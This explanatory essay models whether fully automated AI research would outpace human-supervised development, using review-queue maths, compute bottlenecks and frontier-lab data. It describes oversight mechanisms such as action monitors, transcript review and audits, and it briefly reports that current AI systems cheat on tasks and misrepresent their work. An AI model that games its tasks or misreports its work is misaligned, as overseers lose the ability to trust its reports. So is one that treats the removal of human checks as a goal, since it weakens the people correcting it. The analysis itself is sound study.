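# Competition between fully automated AI research and human-supervised AI development

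## What the two kinds of AI development are, and what overtaking means

AI research is all the work of making better AI systems: choosing ideas, writing code, running experiments, training models and evaluating them. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that machines might one day do the rest to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

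Competing companies now develop AI, a situation Good did not have in mind. Some of them may come to run their research without people while others keep people in charge of it, and it is an open question which would get ahead. A developer that removed people would no longer have to wait for them, but it would also lose whoever was catching the mistakes and picking the problems, so it might move very fast in a poor direction. At the July 2025 workshop on which Toner and colleagues report, participants with strong views disagreed about how automation would proceed. One camp expected rapid progress to a high degree of automation, and the other expected slower progress and an early plateau. The report adds that new data may not settle the matter, because the camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

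### One research cycle, and the places for a person in it

A research cycle is one round from an idea through an experiment to a decision about what to do next. Epoch AI, a research institute, listed the tasks in this cycle because the standard American catalogue of occupations describes them too broadly to track automation. According to a summary by Envisioning, the list has more than sixty tasks under six headings: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

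In a hypothetical project, a team suspects that a language model learns arithmetic faster if it sees worked solutions early in training. Someone decides that the idea deserves computing time, designs a test, such as training two small models on the same data in a different order, and picks the score that will compare them. Someone also has to write the code, start the runs and watch for crashes, then check whether the difference between the scores is real or noise and write up the answer. The team then tries the idea on a bigger model or drops it. A person or an AI system can do each of these steps. Toner and colleagues separate research-scientist tasks (forming hypotheses, ranking ideas, allocating computing power, making sense of odd results) from research-engineer tasks (coding, monitoring, fixing bugs). At the time of their workshop, AI systems seemed to help most with the engineering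 tasks.

People can be involved at several points in this cycle. One way to distinguish these points is to ask what would happen if everyone went home on Friday and the AI systems kept working.

| What the person does | What happens over the weekend |
|---|---|
| Sets the goals | Work goes on until the AI systems reach the current goal, then stops |
| Chooses the experiments | Experiments already under way finish; no new ones start |
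| Approves certain steps, such as a large training run | Work goes on up to the next such step and waits there |
| Reviews the results | Results pile up, and nothing builds on them until Monday |
| Can only halt the work | Everything goes on |

A *fully automated pipeline* (the bottom row) is AI research in which AI systems choose, run and judge the work, and which can continue without any human decision. A developer can keep an off switch and still count as fully automated, because the switch doesn't slow the work until somebody uses it. A *supervised pipeline* (every other row) is AI research in which people choose directions, check results or approve steps, though AI systems may do most of the work. Real developers usually occupy several rows at once.

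Under this definition, a pipeline counts as supervised if even one decision on the way from one cycle to the next requires a person, even if AI systems do every other task on Epoch AI's list without help. The definition covers only research. Toner and colleagues note that a developer also has to raise money, hire staff and buy or rent computing hardware, and people could go on doing all of that at a company whose research runs without them.

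### Two small examples

The AI Scientist, the subject of a *Nature* paper in March 2026, comes close to fully automated research, but only for the work of producing one paper. Chan and colleagues describe it as an early proof of concept in which the pipeline generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop attached to a top machine-learning conference. This is a modest achievement, since the paper passed only the first round of review and the workshop reportedly accepted about 70% of submissions. The system also did not use its findings to build an improved AI Scientist.

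In the same month, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published autoresearch, a system in which the person's work comes at the start. Kahn (2026) explains in *The Karpathy Loop* that a person writes a plain text file telling an AI agent (a model that can act on a computer as well as write text) what to do, what to leave alone and when to stop. The agent then changes the training code of a small language model, trains it for a fixed time, checks one score and tries again. In two days, it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. By Karpathy's own measurement, applying these changes together to a somewhat larger model cut its training time by 11%.

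Over a weekend, autoresearch looks fully automated, because nobody needed to decide anything during those two days. Over a month, it looks only partly automated, because a person chose the goal and the score and later applied the 20 changes to the larger model. It is therefore more useful to know how long a pipeline can run before it needs a person than whether a person is involved at all.

The set-up was also easy. The training code was only 630 lines, while codebases at frontier developers (the companies with the most capable models) are orders of magnitude larger, and the agent could judge each change by one quick score. Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for better model designs. He answered that those methods were far weaker, since his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. He seems right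 about the difference, but it doesn't show whether the approach would work at a larger scale. Karpathy expects every frontier developer to do this with swarms of agents, promoting good ideas to larger and larger models, while people "(optionally) contribute on the edges".

### Where the frontier developers stand

The most detailed public numbers come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company puts Claude's share of the code that it merged in May 2026 at more than 80%, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reached production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It probably runs a little low, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from automatic generators and not from people. (Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.)

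However, the share of code Claude writes doesn't measure its share of the research, because engineers still direct and review the work. Anthropic reports that Claude is far behind skilled people at choosing goals in both engineering and research. In an AI safety study from April 2026, Claude agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic's people have largely stopped writing code themselves, but they still do the work in the table's top row.

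In September 2026 the company tried to measure the research side more directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype index of how much of its AI research Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* sets out the levels, which Anthropic took from Epoch AI:

- AL0: AI plays no part in the task.
- AL3: AI collaborates. It can do large portions of a task under close human direction.
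- AL4: AI leads. It can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI works autonomously. It finds the problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution and deploys it, with no person involved.

By this measure, Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. (Chan and colleagues give the starting point as 1% in March.) More than 90% of the work had reached AL3 or higher, but none of the measured work had reached AL5.

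The 26% figure is uncertain. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists the use of AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work among the difficulties the company acknowledges, along with the lack of any standard method. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is also vague, since "close direction" and "a high-level prompt" differ only by degree, and a slightly generous rater could move a good deal of work from AL3 to AL4. The trend is easier to believe than the level. The zero at AL5 is the most reliable number, because a lenient rater would have rated work too high.

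Mint also reports figures that illustrate the bottom row of the table. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked each action before the agent took it, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A slower system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 a week reached a person. Anthropic's pipeline is not fully automated, because people also set the directions and judge the results. It would count as fully automated if people only reviewed those transcripts.

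OpenAI describes a similar arrangement. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction. It said people still set the company's research priorities. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Google, in a statement quoted by Chan and colleagues, reports that its staff use AI to varying degrees in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, which is compatible with nearly any row of the table.

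The newest outside evidence, from November 2026, is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The public version keeps the conclusions but omits most of the most informative evidence, at Anthropic's request. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, which the researchers use largely as an assistant while they stay in control of the process. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic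 co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had found AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

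No frontier developer is publicly known to run a fully automated pipeline, but the good evidence concerns only one company, which chose what to release. Toner and colleagues also warn that a large acceleration could happen in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects at first. The competition observable today is between supervised developers at different points on the scale.

### Four senses of overtaking

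People who argue over whether automated research would "win" often have different victories in mind.

The weakest sense of overtaking is a faster rate of progress. The relative speed, *m*, is the automated developer's rate of progress divided by the supervised developer's, after losses from errors and stoppages. If *m* is 1.5, the automated developer gains half a month on its rival every month, though it may still be far behind. METR's doubling is also a finding about rate, but it compares Anthropic with its own past, so it doesn't give a value for *m*.

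In the next sense, the automated developer overtakes the supervised one when its best internal model becomes better than the supervised developer's. The natural measure is the lead, in months of progress at the supervised developer's pace. This sense matters most for research itself, since developers use their newest models to help develop the next ones before customers see them.

Having a better model is different from having a better released product, and the gap between the two can be wide. The Indian Express reports that the systems behind Anthropic's recent acceleration are unreleased models, with training runs that ended between July and October 2026. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the commentator Peter Wildeford, who argues that the acceleration shows up only when these models are counted. An outsider who compared released products would have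 missed it. Toner and colleagues expect the gap between internal and public systems to grow if research speeds up, so a developer might overtake its rival months before outsiders could tell. A developer that releases everything immediately may also sell the best product while a more secretive competitor has the better model.

The strongest sense of overtaking is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals and governments can no longer check whoever holds it. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. But they also point out that the spread of capabilities to others may preserve existing checks, and that even a superhuman system may have to wait for laboratory experiments, specialized materials and regulators. A six-month lead on a benchmark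 is far short of a decisive advantage, and an argument for overtaking in a weaker sense does not establish overtaking in this one.

### The claim that automation wins

The case for the automated developer is simple enough to set out as a numbered argument.

1. People slow the research cycle. Their decisions lie on its critical path, the chain of steps that sets how long a cycle takes, so the work waits for them.
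2. Removing people loses little quality. AI systems choose problems and judge results nearly as well, and the extra errors cost less than the waiting did.
3. The saved time compounds. Faster cycles produce better AI systems, and these make the following cycles faster still.
4. Rivals cannot copy the gains quickly, whether by imitation, by hiring staff away or by theft.
5. Nothing makes the automated developer stop, neither an accident nor a government nor its own loss of trust in its systems.

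Therefore a fully automated developer overtakes a supervised one and stays ahead.

The first two premises, if true, establish only a faster rate of progress. To pass a rival that starts with a lead, a developer has to sustain that rate, and copying and stoppages affect whether it can. Compounding is not strictly necessary, because a steady advantage in speed eventually closes any fixed lead. But without compounding, that may take years, and a decisive strategic advantage becomes hard to picture.

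There are already reasons to doubt each premise. Chan and colleagues note that today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, which bears on quality. They also list frictions, such as diminishing returns and limited computing power, that could stop gains from compounding. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly by arguing that the details might show other developers how to go faster, which suggests he thinks the gains can be copied.

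The first premise has the most direct support. Anthropic found that once Claude was producing more code, human review became a bottleneck. The company connects this to Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the other parts limit the overall pace. It sketches several futures, including one in which people still set directions and judge results, so human work continues to limit the pace, and another in which AI systems build their own successors and the pace depends on the supply of computing power. It thinks the evidence points to the supervised future for now.

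Human-supervised development would also be fast, because AI does most of the work there too. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires good research taste (skill at choosing problems, judging which results to trust and seeing when an approach is a dead end), progress would still compound, with each person steering far more work than before. Better models also speed up a supervised pipeline. The two developers differ in the last slice of the work, where the supervised developer still has a person decide. It loses time waiting for those decisions and gains whatever that person's judgement is worth.

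## How much time people add to a research cycle

People slow a research cycle only when work has to wait for them, and the delay matters more when the rest of the work is fast. Waiting two days for a manager's reply adds little to three months of coding and experiments, but it adds a lot if AI systems do the same work in a week.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law puts numbers on this. Call the length of the original cycle 1, and let *h* be the share of it that people take up. AI then makes everything else *s* times faster. The human part still takes *h*, the rest now takes (1 − *h*)/*s*, and the speed-up is the old length divided by the new one:

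supervised speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Suppose a research cycle takes 100 hours, of which people account for 10, and AI does the other 90 hours of work 20 times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 4.5, so the supervised cycle takes 14.5 hours, a 6.9-fold speedup. If AI also does the people's part 20 times faster, the whole cycle takes 5 hours, a 20-fold speedup. The fully automated pipeline then completes 2.9 cycles for every supervised one.

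The supervised pipeline can never gain more than 1/*h*, which is tenfold here, because the 10 human hours remain however fast the AI systems get. Dividing one speed-up by the other gives the automated pipeline's advantage as 1 + *h*(*s* − 1), so a small human share matters little at first and a great deal later:

| People's share of the original cycle | AI twice as fast | AI 20 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast |
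|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 2.9 | 10.9 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 6.7 | 30.7 |

These figures measure only the advantage in cycles completed, while the relative speed *m* also counts losses from errors and stoppages. They also assume that AI speeds up every step equally, but having an AI system write the code for a training run doesn't make the run 20 times shorter.

It is also easy to use the wrong value for *h*, which is people's share of the time before the speed-up. After the speed-up in the example, people take 10 of the 14.5 hours, or 69%. Using that share as *h* would give an advantage of 14 instead of 2.9.

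*h* can also change. If AI-written summaries halve the time people need, the supervised cycle in the example falls to 9.5 hours and the automated advantage to 1.9. Toner and colleagues describe one model in which AI never learns certain tasks, so people keep limiting the pace, and another in which AI soon overcomes each bottleneck and human involvement drops towards zero. In their "expanding pie" model, progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution, which add to *h* as fast as AI reduces it.

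### Review as a queue

AI systems that work faster also produce more for people to check, which can create a backlog. Amdahl's law doesn't account for this because it treats the time people take as fixed.

In the simplest model of a queue, changes arrive at random, one reviewer takes them in order, and some reviews take longer than others. The average time in days to clear a change, including its wait, is 1 divided by the gap between daily capacity and daily arrivals. A reviewer who can handle 10 changes a day takes an average of half a day to clear each one if 8 arrive daily, two days if 9.5 arrive, and ten days if 9.9 arrive. Going from 8 to 9.5 adds 19% more work but makes the delay four times as long. At 10 or more arrivals a day, the backlog grows without limit. At 12 a day, for example, it reaches 60 changes after 30 working days.

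Reading takes a tenth of a day in every case, and the rest of the delay is waiting. Delays grow so sharply because a reviewer can't use quiet hours to review work that hasn't arrived yet, and one who is nearly always busy has little spare time to clear a backlog after a rush. A developer with an overloaded queue has to add reviewers, slow the AI systems down or review less.

### When a human check costs no time

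A human check adds no time to the cycle if it finishes while other work is still running. During a 12-hour experiment, for example, a person can spend three hours reviewing the code for the next one. People can also choose directions in advance, such as by leaving a list of approved experiments on Friday for the AI systems to work through. This should often be practical, since Anthropic reports that its staff, working with AI, come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue. Approving experiments in advance stops working when the result of one determines whether the next is worth running.

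Checks on the critical path can slow research a great deal, even if the person decides instantly. The five-hour automated cycle from the first example, run day and night, can be completed 134 times in four weeks. If one person working nine to five on weekdays has to approve every cycle, the total falls to 40. A cycle that starts at nine ends at two, and the person approves it at once, but the next ends at seven in the evening and waits until morning, or until Monday if it ends on a Friday. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* points out that AI staff neither sleep nor eat, but in this example they spend most of the week waiting for approval. *h* therefore has to include the time that work spends waiting for people as well as the time people spend working.

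| Arrangement | Cycles in four weeks | Automated advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody approves anything | 134 | – |
| People approve one large training run, after two days' thought | 125 | 1.08 |
| Someone on call day and night approves every cycle within an hour | 112 | 1.2 |
| Someone in office hours approves every cycle at once | 40 | 3.4 |

Every row except the first describes a supervised pipeline. In cycle time, the lightest supervision is far closer to full automation than to the heaviest supervision. Even the second row overstates the delay, because smaller experiments could continue during the two days.

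A lab can also avoid the wait by letting the AI systems continue and reviewing their work afterward. About 13 five-hour cycles fit between Friday at five and Monday at nine. Suppose each cycle builds on the one before, and on Monday a reviewer rejects 5% of them along with everything built on those. On average, about nine cycles survive. If the reviewer rejects 20%, about four survive, which is still more than the one cycle a pipeline would finish if it waited for approval. The lab loses work instead of time, and how much it loses depends on how often the AI systems go wrong. Reviewing afterward doesn't work for steps that nobody can undo, such as deleting data or releasing a model.

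Reviewers can also check a sample of the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors pick some pieces of research and question the people responsible, who answer without AI help, to find out whether they understand the work. If a share *f* of all pieces would fail, *n* random audits catch at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. When 25% of the work is badly understood, 17 audits per quarter detect the problem 99% of the time, whether the developer produces 100 or 100,000 pieces of research. When only 5% is badly understood, 17 audits detect it 58% of the time, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits.

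Sampling of this kind takes very little time, but it can detect only a general decline and will miss most individual mistakes. A failed audit would also stop work, since the proposal pauses any release that depends on the failed piece until the team fixes the problem. Nobody has yet tried the proposal at a frontier developer. Under it, auditors track the points where developers already need approval, such as large-scale training, internal use and outside release. These are sensible places for the few checks that everyone waits for.

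### What happened when code outran its reviewers

The best evidence on what organizations do with an overloaded queue comes from outside AI research. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, the study compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

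Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. The researchers' main estimate of AI's own contribution is lower, at 1.46 times, and some stricter methods gave less. Whatever the cause, each reviewer's load roughly doubled, because the company's total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. With the same growth, a team that had received 8 changes a day and could review 10 would receive about 25 and could review 15.

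The company did not end up with an endless backlog, because it stopped sending everything to people:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The delays followed the course the queue model predicts. In the worst part of 2025, one merged change in ten took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. That figure then fell, but only because more changes were merged without substantive human review. Among changes that did get such a review, the slowest tenth took more than 63 hours before the surge, more than 114 at the peak, and more than 73 in 2026. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month.

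Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that got merged slipped from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. They claim only that there was no sudden drop. These figures don't show that the skipped reviews were unnecessary, because the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once reviewers become more lenient, and a count of reversals misses any fault that nobody has noticed. Mistakes may also be more serious in AI research than in customer-support software, since, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, a flaw that gets into a trained model is hard to remove and may be impossible to detect.

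The finding that AI-written changes take longer is compatible with the open-source studies that seem to contradict it, because changes that aren't reviewed don't have to wait for a reviewer. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, perhaps because they were narrower in scope. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without any explicit review.

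Human review has also declined in open-source AI projects. Bodkin and colleagues compared pull requests at 224 organizations in early 2024 with those from late 2025 to mid-2026. By the end, the typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code. People still reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, but they wrote less than half as many comments per line of code. For pull requests with detectable AI use, comments fell to 36% of the earlier rate. People reviewed under 30% of pull requests from accounts that submit changes in bulk, usually with automation, down from about half. Such a large drop in comments, both with and without detectable AI use, seems more likely to reflect reviewers running out of attention than better code.

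### What the frontier developers report

Anthropic already counts review among its bottlenecks, and it expects people to review code instead of writing it once AI code is as good as theirs. The company argues that if people can't keep up, human review will become the bottleneck to AI development. The volume of code makes this plausible. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* adds that many pull requests are skimmed rather than read closely. That page advertises a reviewing tool, so the company had a reason to stress the problem, but the claim matches what He and colleagues measured elsewhere.

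People step in while an agent is working as well as at review. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) used an AI classifier to examine sessions between OpenAI's researchers and coding agents from January to July 2026, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed for them. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention.

This figure shows that people are often needed, but it doesn't measure how long they delayed the work. An intervention might have been a ten-second correction from a researcher who was already watching, or it might have come after the agent had been stuck overnight. The figure also covers only tasks that succeeded and whose outcome the classifier could determine. Still, an agent that needs help on every second task of this length can't run unattended through a weekend of tasks that depend on one another,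 whatever the approval policy is. For now, part of the time people add goes to help that the AI systems need, and a developer that removed its people would lose that help along with the delay.

OpenAI's other figures suggest that human attention is getting scarcer relative to the work. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. People still decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up a system. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law would predict.

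Supervised research also removes some human delays. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took these problems to coding agents, and one team has stopped holding sessions. Those researchers no longer wait for a colleague to be free, and they still control the research. Crediting all such savings to full automation would exaggerate its advantage.

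### Whether AI reviewers remove the delay

AI systems can review code when people are too slow to do it. Anthropic runs its automated reviewer on nearly every pull request, and the company says an average review takes around 20 minutes (InfoQ, 2026). The share of pull requests that got substantive comments rose from 16% before the tool to 54% afterwards. Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as wrong. In a separate analysis of past incidents on claude.ai, the company estimated that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible.

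A person still has to approve each change, however, so the AI review tool shortens the wait only if it helps people get through more changes. That can help a lot when the reviewer is close to capacity. With 9.5 changes arriving a day, raising a reviewer's capacity from 10 a day to 15 cuts the average wait from two days to about a fifth of a day. But if the AI systems then triple their output, the reviewer will be overloaded.

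The human delay disappears only when someone allows the AI reviewer to approve changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviews had spread to most pull requests, but those that also got a careful human review stayed slow. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, and the human delay for those changes shrank. People there now decided which kinds of change could skip human review, rather than judging each one.

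Frontier developers seem to be moving the same way. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, has described stages of AI adoption and placed Anthropic at the third. In Bodkin and colleagues' summary, people at that stage manage development by exception only, stepping in when something looks wrong, as they already do with the automated monitoring of Anthropic's agents. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who writes that he barely looks at raw code anymore. If the people who handle the exceptions no longer know the code, their review may be mostly a formality. Managing by exception saves time regardless of how much quality a careful reviewer would add, which experiments would need to measure.

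AI reviewers therefore speed up a supervised pipeline by making it more like an automated one, and a developer can automate much of its review while people keep the largest decisions. In the four-week example, a rival that removed the last human approval, the one before the large training run, would be only 8% faster. The advantage would grow if faster research made large runs more frequent. If there were one a week, and the supervised developer did no other work during each two-day wait for approval, it would lose 29% of its time, and its automated rival would complete 1.4 cycles for every one the supervised developer completed.

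## Limits that slow both kinds of pipeline

Chip speed limits how quickly a training run can finish, whether people or AI wrote the code, and cells in a laboratory dish grow at the same rate for an automated company as for a supervised one. These delays add the same amount of time to both developers' cycles, so the hours added by human supervision make less difference to their relative speed.

Waiting for experiments reduces the advantage of removing people. In the 100-hour cycle from the example of Amdahl's law, people took 10 hours, and AI did the other 90 hours of work 20 times faster. Suppose instead that 30 of those 90 hours are waits for experiments, which AI can't shorten. The supervised cycle then takes 30 + 10 + 3 = 43 hours, a 2.3-fold speed-up, and the automated cycle takes 30 + 3.5 = 33.5 hours, a 3.0-fold speed-up. The automated cycle is now 1.28 times as fast as the supervised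 one, down from 2.9 times in the original example.

In general, let *c* be the share of the original cycle that neither developer can shorten on the computers it has. Then:

automated advantage = (*c* + *h* + (1 − *c* − *h*)/*s*) / (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*s*)

As AI gets faster, this approaches 1 + *h*/*c*. With *h* at 10%, the advantage is:

| Fixed share *c* | AI 20 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Ceiling, however fast AI gets |
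|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 10.9 | none |
| 10% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

If people do half of their 10 hours of work while an experiment is running, the supervised cycle in the example takes 38 hours and the advantage drops to 1.13.

The size of *c* therefore matters a great deal, but it is not well known. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much lengthy processes such as training runs slow AI research.

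### Experiment compute

Experiment compute is the computing power a developer uses to test ideas, excluding final training runs and the running of AI researchers. It takes up a large part of the budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments, broadly defined as any training that didn't directly produce a public model.

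Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person, which would provide 900 times as much mental work. Compute for experiments would keep growing at its usual rate, and the copies would run on additional chips. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. Most of them named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips.

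If 900 times the labour gives only 2 to 20 times the progress, Amdahl's law implies that between 5% and 50% of the work did not speed up at all. With *h* at 10%, removing people could then give at most a threefold advantage if *c* is 5%, or a 1.2-fold advantage if *c* is 50%. The progress estimates are rough guesses made in March 2024 by five people whom the interviewers found through their professional contacts, but they suggest that *c* is well above zero.

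### Whether researchers can replace chips

A developer short of chips can try to get more out of each one by giving researchers more time to choose experiments carefully, or to test an idea at a small scale before paying for a large test. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of chips to researchers by σ%. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If they are complements, extra researchers soon achieve little without extra chips.

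The usual formula, with equal weight on compute *K* and labour *L*, is:

research effort = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose a developer's AI systems give it 100 times as much research labour, and its supply of chips stays the same:

| σ | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 2.58 | 35-fold |

At σ = 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the effort.

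*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for frontier AI. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, the price of compute and the amount each company used. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that decade, and the companies' compute per employee rose more than proportionally. The resulting estimate is σ = 2.58, which suggests that researchers and compute are good substitutes.

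In their second version, Whitfill and Wu instead assumed that a company needs experiments close to the size of its best current model, rather than raw computing power. Such experiments became more expensive over the decade because frontier models grew faster than computing got cheaper. The companies still shifted their spending from staff towards compute, presumably because they couldn't easily replace these experiments. The estimate is σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace frontier-sized experiments at all.

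The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments have to grow with the frontier model. If they don't, cheap chips and plentiful AI labour can speed up research a great deal. If they do, a tenfold increase in the size of frontier models lets researchers test only a tenth as many ideas on the same chips. More efficient algorithms don't help, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiment and the frontier run by the same factor. Whitfill and Wu conclude that a software-only intelligence explosion is plausible if compute and labour are substitutes and implausible if they are complements. If they are complements, an explosion would require each discovery to make the next so much easier that human researchers alone could set one off.

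If two rivals have the same number of chips, the one with more research labour progresses faster when σ is high. When σ is near zero, both progress at about the pace their chips allow, so removing human reviewers speeds up research very little.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. A wrong but constant ratio would not distort the estimates, but if the true ratio changed over time, both could be off. They warn that the second could be badly wrong, because the assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance. The first estimate is also less stable than they suggest. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but a different way of calculating compute prices lowers it from 2.58, which indicates substitutes,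 to 0.89, which indicates complements.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. They propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Two of the same economists write in a METR research note that they don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming.

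### Long training runs

Chan and colleagues say current frontier training runs can take three months or more. According to Epoch AI, the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point. A model learns from data in batches, and each batch has to update the model before the next can use it. Within a batch, each layer of the network needs the output of the layer before. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) identifies these two sequences of dependent steps as the main obstacle to splitting the work further. More chips also have to exchange more data every second. For the technology it studied, the paper puts the absolute limit at about 10^31 operations, beyond which delays in moving data make it impossible to finish a run in the time allowed.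 Developers have already gone from training the original Transformer on 8 chips for 12 hours to training Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 chips for about two months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*.

Progress in hardware and algorithms also limits how long a training run should last. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argued that a run of more than 14 or 15 months would do worse than one that started later and used the improvements. Epoch AI has since put the economic limit at about nine months, and expected frontier runs to reach it around 2027.

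This argument implies that runs should get shorter as research gets faster. A developer that waits to start has better algorithms but less time to train. If algorithms improve at a continuous rate of *g* a year and the chips stay the same, the best run for any given deadline lasts 1/*g* years. One of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues use is a threefold improvement each year, which makes *g* about 1.1 and the best run about 11 months. If research went twice as fast, the best run would last about five and a half months, and if it went ten times as fast, about one month. Training runs are therefore only partly a fixed delay, although a month is still a long time for a developer whose other work takes days.

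### Data and feedback from the physical world

Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly got around this limit by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of the answers. AI research is well suited to this method, because an agent can change some code, run it and see whether training got faster.

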